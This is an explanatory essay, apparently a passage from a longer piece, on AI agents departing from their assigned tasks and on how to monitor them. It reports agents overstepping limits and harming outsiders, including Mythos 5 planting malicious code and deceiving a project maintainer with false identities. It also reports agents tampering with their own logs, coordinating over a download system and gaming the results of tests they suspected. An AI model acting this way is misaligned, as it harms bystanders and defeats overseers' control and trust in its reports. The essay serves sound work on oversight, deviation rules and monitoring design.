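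Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

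In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

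The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the exercise. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had seemed unnecessary with well-trained models. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

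Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. One reason the model gave was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. It took these as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

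The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and edited Mythos 5's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued the attack in all of these replays, although with more evidence it said more often, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The explicit instruction helped a great deal, but an attack rate of 12 percent is still far too high.

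Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning," because its invalid arguments always supported continuing the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

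AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1 percent or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so their low rates may not hold when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the information it was receiving was fabricated, so it may not have expected to harm anyone.

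Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored." Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long an action outside the plan can go unnoticed. After searching about 141,000 records, the company found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. That search had missed some of the records, and the company found a fourth case only in August, seven months after it happened.

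### How often agents go beyond their task

The tasks in these incidents were about hacking and many were impossible, so the incidents don't show how agents behave in ordinary work. To study more routine behaviour, Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, borrowed the cohort study from public health. Researchers in a cohort study follow a defined group of people and record what they do and what happens to them. Studies of this kind linked smoking to disease. Because researchers know how many people they followed, they can calculate rates.

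Jiang and Colditz followed 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order and kept a notebook from one task to the next. The instructions named the files each task needed and said the others in the folder were not part of the task, but did not forbid opening them. The researchers counted opening an unneeded file in the folder as curiosity. They counted an agent as probing if it looked outside the folder, searched or inspected the machine, tried something the system blocked, or used private information it had found.

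| | Tasks | Agents that did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 834 of 3,600 (23%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Probing | 641 of 3,600 (18%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the agents never probed, while the rest did so in about half of their tasks on average. Curiosity fell with experience, from 32 percent of the first six tasks to 19 percent of the later twelve. But probing stayed at 17 to 19 percent throughout, so an operator shouldn't expect it to decline without intervention.

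Once an agent had shown curiosity in a task, its odds of probing were about twice as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing. But some tasks may prompt both curiosity and probing, and the researchers could adjust only for the causes they had measured.

Listing the contents of a neighbouring folder counts as probing, and a careful human analyst might do that to find a missing file, so the 18 percent figure is not a rate of misconduct. The study did not judge intent or measure harm, and it took place in an artificial environment, so agents in real use may probe more or less. It does show that small departures are common even when the work is dull and possible to finish.

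### What a stopping boundary cannot detect

A stopping boundary responds only to recorded outcomes, so an action that doesn't affect them doesn't make the boundary more likely to stop the experiment. Suppose the grocery service's agent reads customers' private messages during the substitution experiment, without changing what anyone receives. The rule for refund requests still has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and that chance is no higher because the agent read the messages. A larger experiment or a better statistical test would not help detect this.

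The operator therefore needs to limit what the agent can do as well as watch its results. The refund agent needs to issue refunds up to a fixed amount and read certain complaints, but not to open accounts on other websites or write to people who aren't customers. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. In a later statement, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected." Rate limits and pauses can contain the damage from permitted actions, but blocking unnecessary actions protects bystanders nobody has thought to count.

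Limits can fail too. OpenAI's agents had permission to download software, and they used the download system as a message board. Turner argues that safety tests for automated laboratories should let agents act on the complete system, not just answer questions about it. Before an experiment starts, an operator could likewise have agents look for ways around the limits in a copy of the system that can't reach anyone outside.

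The operator also needs a record of what the agent did. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records it read had tampered with parts of them, so that the record showed a false command or result. All the cases it found were small experiments, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. An operator should keep its main log where the agent can't alter it and compare it with a separate source, such as network traffic. AISI caught Mythos 5 through its network traffic, without relying on the agent's own account.

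### Human investigators break protocols too

One could reply that these problems aren't unique to AI. Doctors enrol patients who don't qualify, forget blood tests and occasionally invent data. The human researchers in the Zurich experiment changed it after the ethics review. Trials still produce useful results, so perhaps agents don't need to follow their plans perfectly either.

Trials can tolerate departures from the plan because sponsors expect them and have a system for handling them. A protocol deviation is any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol. Most are minor, such as a patient coming three days late for a blood test. Under ICH guidance, a deviation is important if it could seriously affect the reliability of the data or the rights, safety or well-being of participants. Site monitors look for deviations, and statisticians normally keep the affected patients in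 their assigned groups. Under US rules, a sponsor that finds a doctor ignoring the protocol must get the doctor to comply or end their part in the trial. The FDA can bar doctors from testing new drugs if they break the rules repeatedly or deliberately.

An operator can copy most of this system and improve on it by having software read every command an agent gives, whereas no one watches everything a doctor does. In the cohort study, fixed rules for detecting probing agreed with a separate AI reviewer on 98.4 percent of tasks, and with a human reviewer on all 50 tasks that person checked.

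But doctors at different hospitals mostly make their own decisions. If one of a trial's 100 hospitals breaks the protocol, the other 99 usually continue as before, so its results stand out against theirs. Agents built on the same model can go wrong together. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face soon joined the attack. A doctor who deviates can also lose a licence or go to prison, which deters other doctors, but withdrawing one agent does nothing to deter the next copy.

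Self-reporting is also less dependable with agents. Trials rely partly on doctors to report their own mistakes. Doctors can rationalize those mistakes, but nurses, patients and site monitors may report them. Mythos 5 had decided that its target was part of the exercise, so it might have reported no deviation. Other software should therefore detect and report an agent's departures from the plan, and people should interpret them.

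### Deviation rules for the grocery service

The service could add the following rules to every plan.

| Departure | Who finds it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A refund goes out a day late | Software that compares actions with the plan | The customer stays in their assigned group, and the final report mentions the delay |
| The agent tries something its permissions block | The system that blocked it | The reviewer reads a summary each week; repeated attempts pause the agent |
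| The agent opens customer records the plan doesn't require | A log the agent can't edit | The experiment pauses and the reviewer investigates |
| The agent contacts someone outside the experiment | Network monitoring | Every agent built on the same model stops after one case |
| A bystander reports an injury | The help desk | The reviewer investigates and can pause the experiment |

A blocked attempt is worth recording even though it did no harm, because it may be the only warning before the agent finds a route that nobody has blocked. When one agent contacts an outsider, the rule is to stop all the agents built on the same model, because the others may be about to do the same.

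The reviewer could get too many reports. If 18 percent of the agent's 1,000 experiments a month involved some probing, the reviewer would get 180 reports a month and need 30 hours to spend ten minutes on each. The service should use software to group the trivial ones, just as clinical trials separate important deviations from minor ones. It should also send the most serious cases to someone outside the company. METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder.

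If the reviewer is asleep when a serious report arrives, the experiment should stay paused until they have read it. OpenAI's agents had a looser rule. One announced a risky step on the message board, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.
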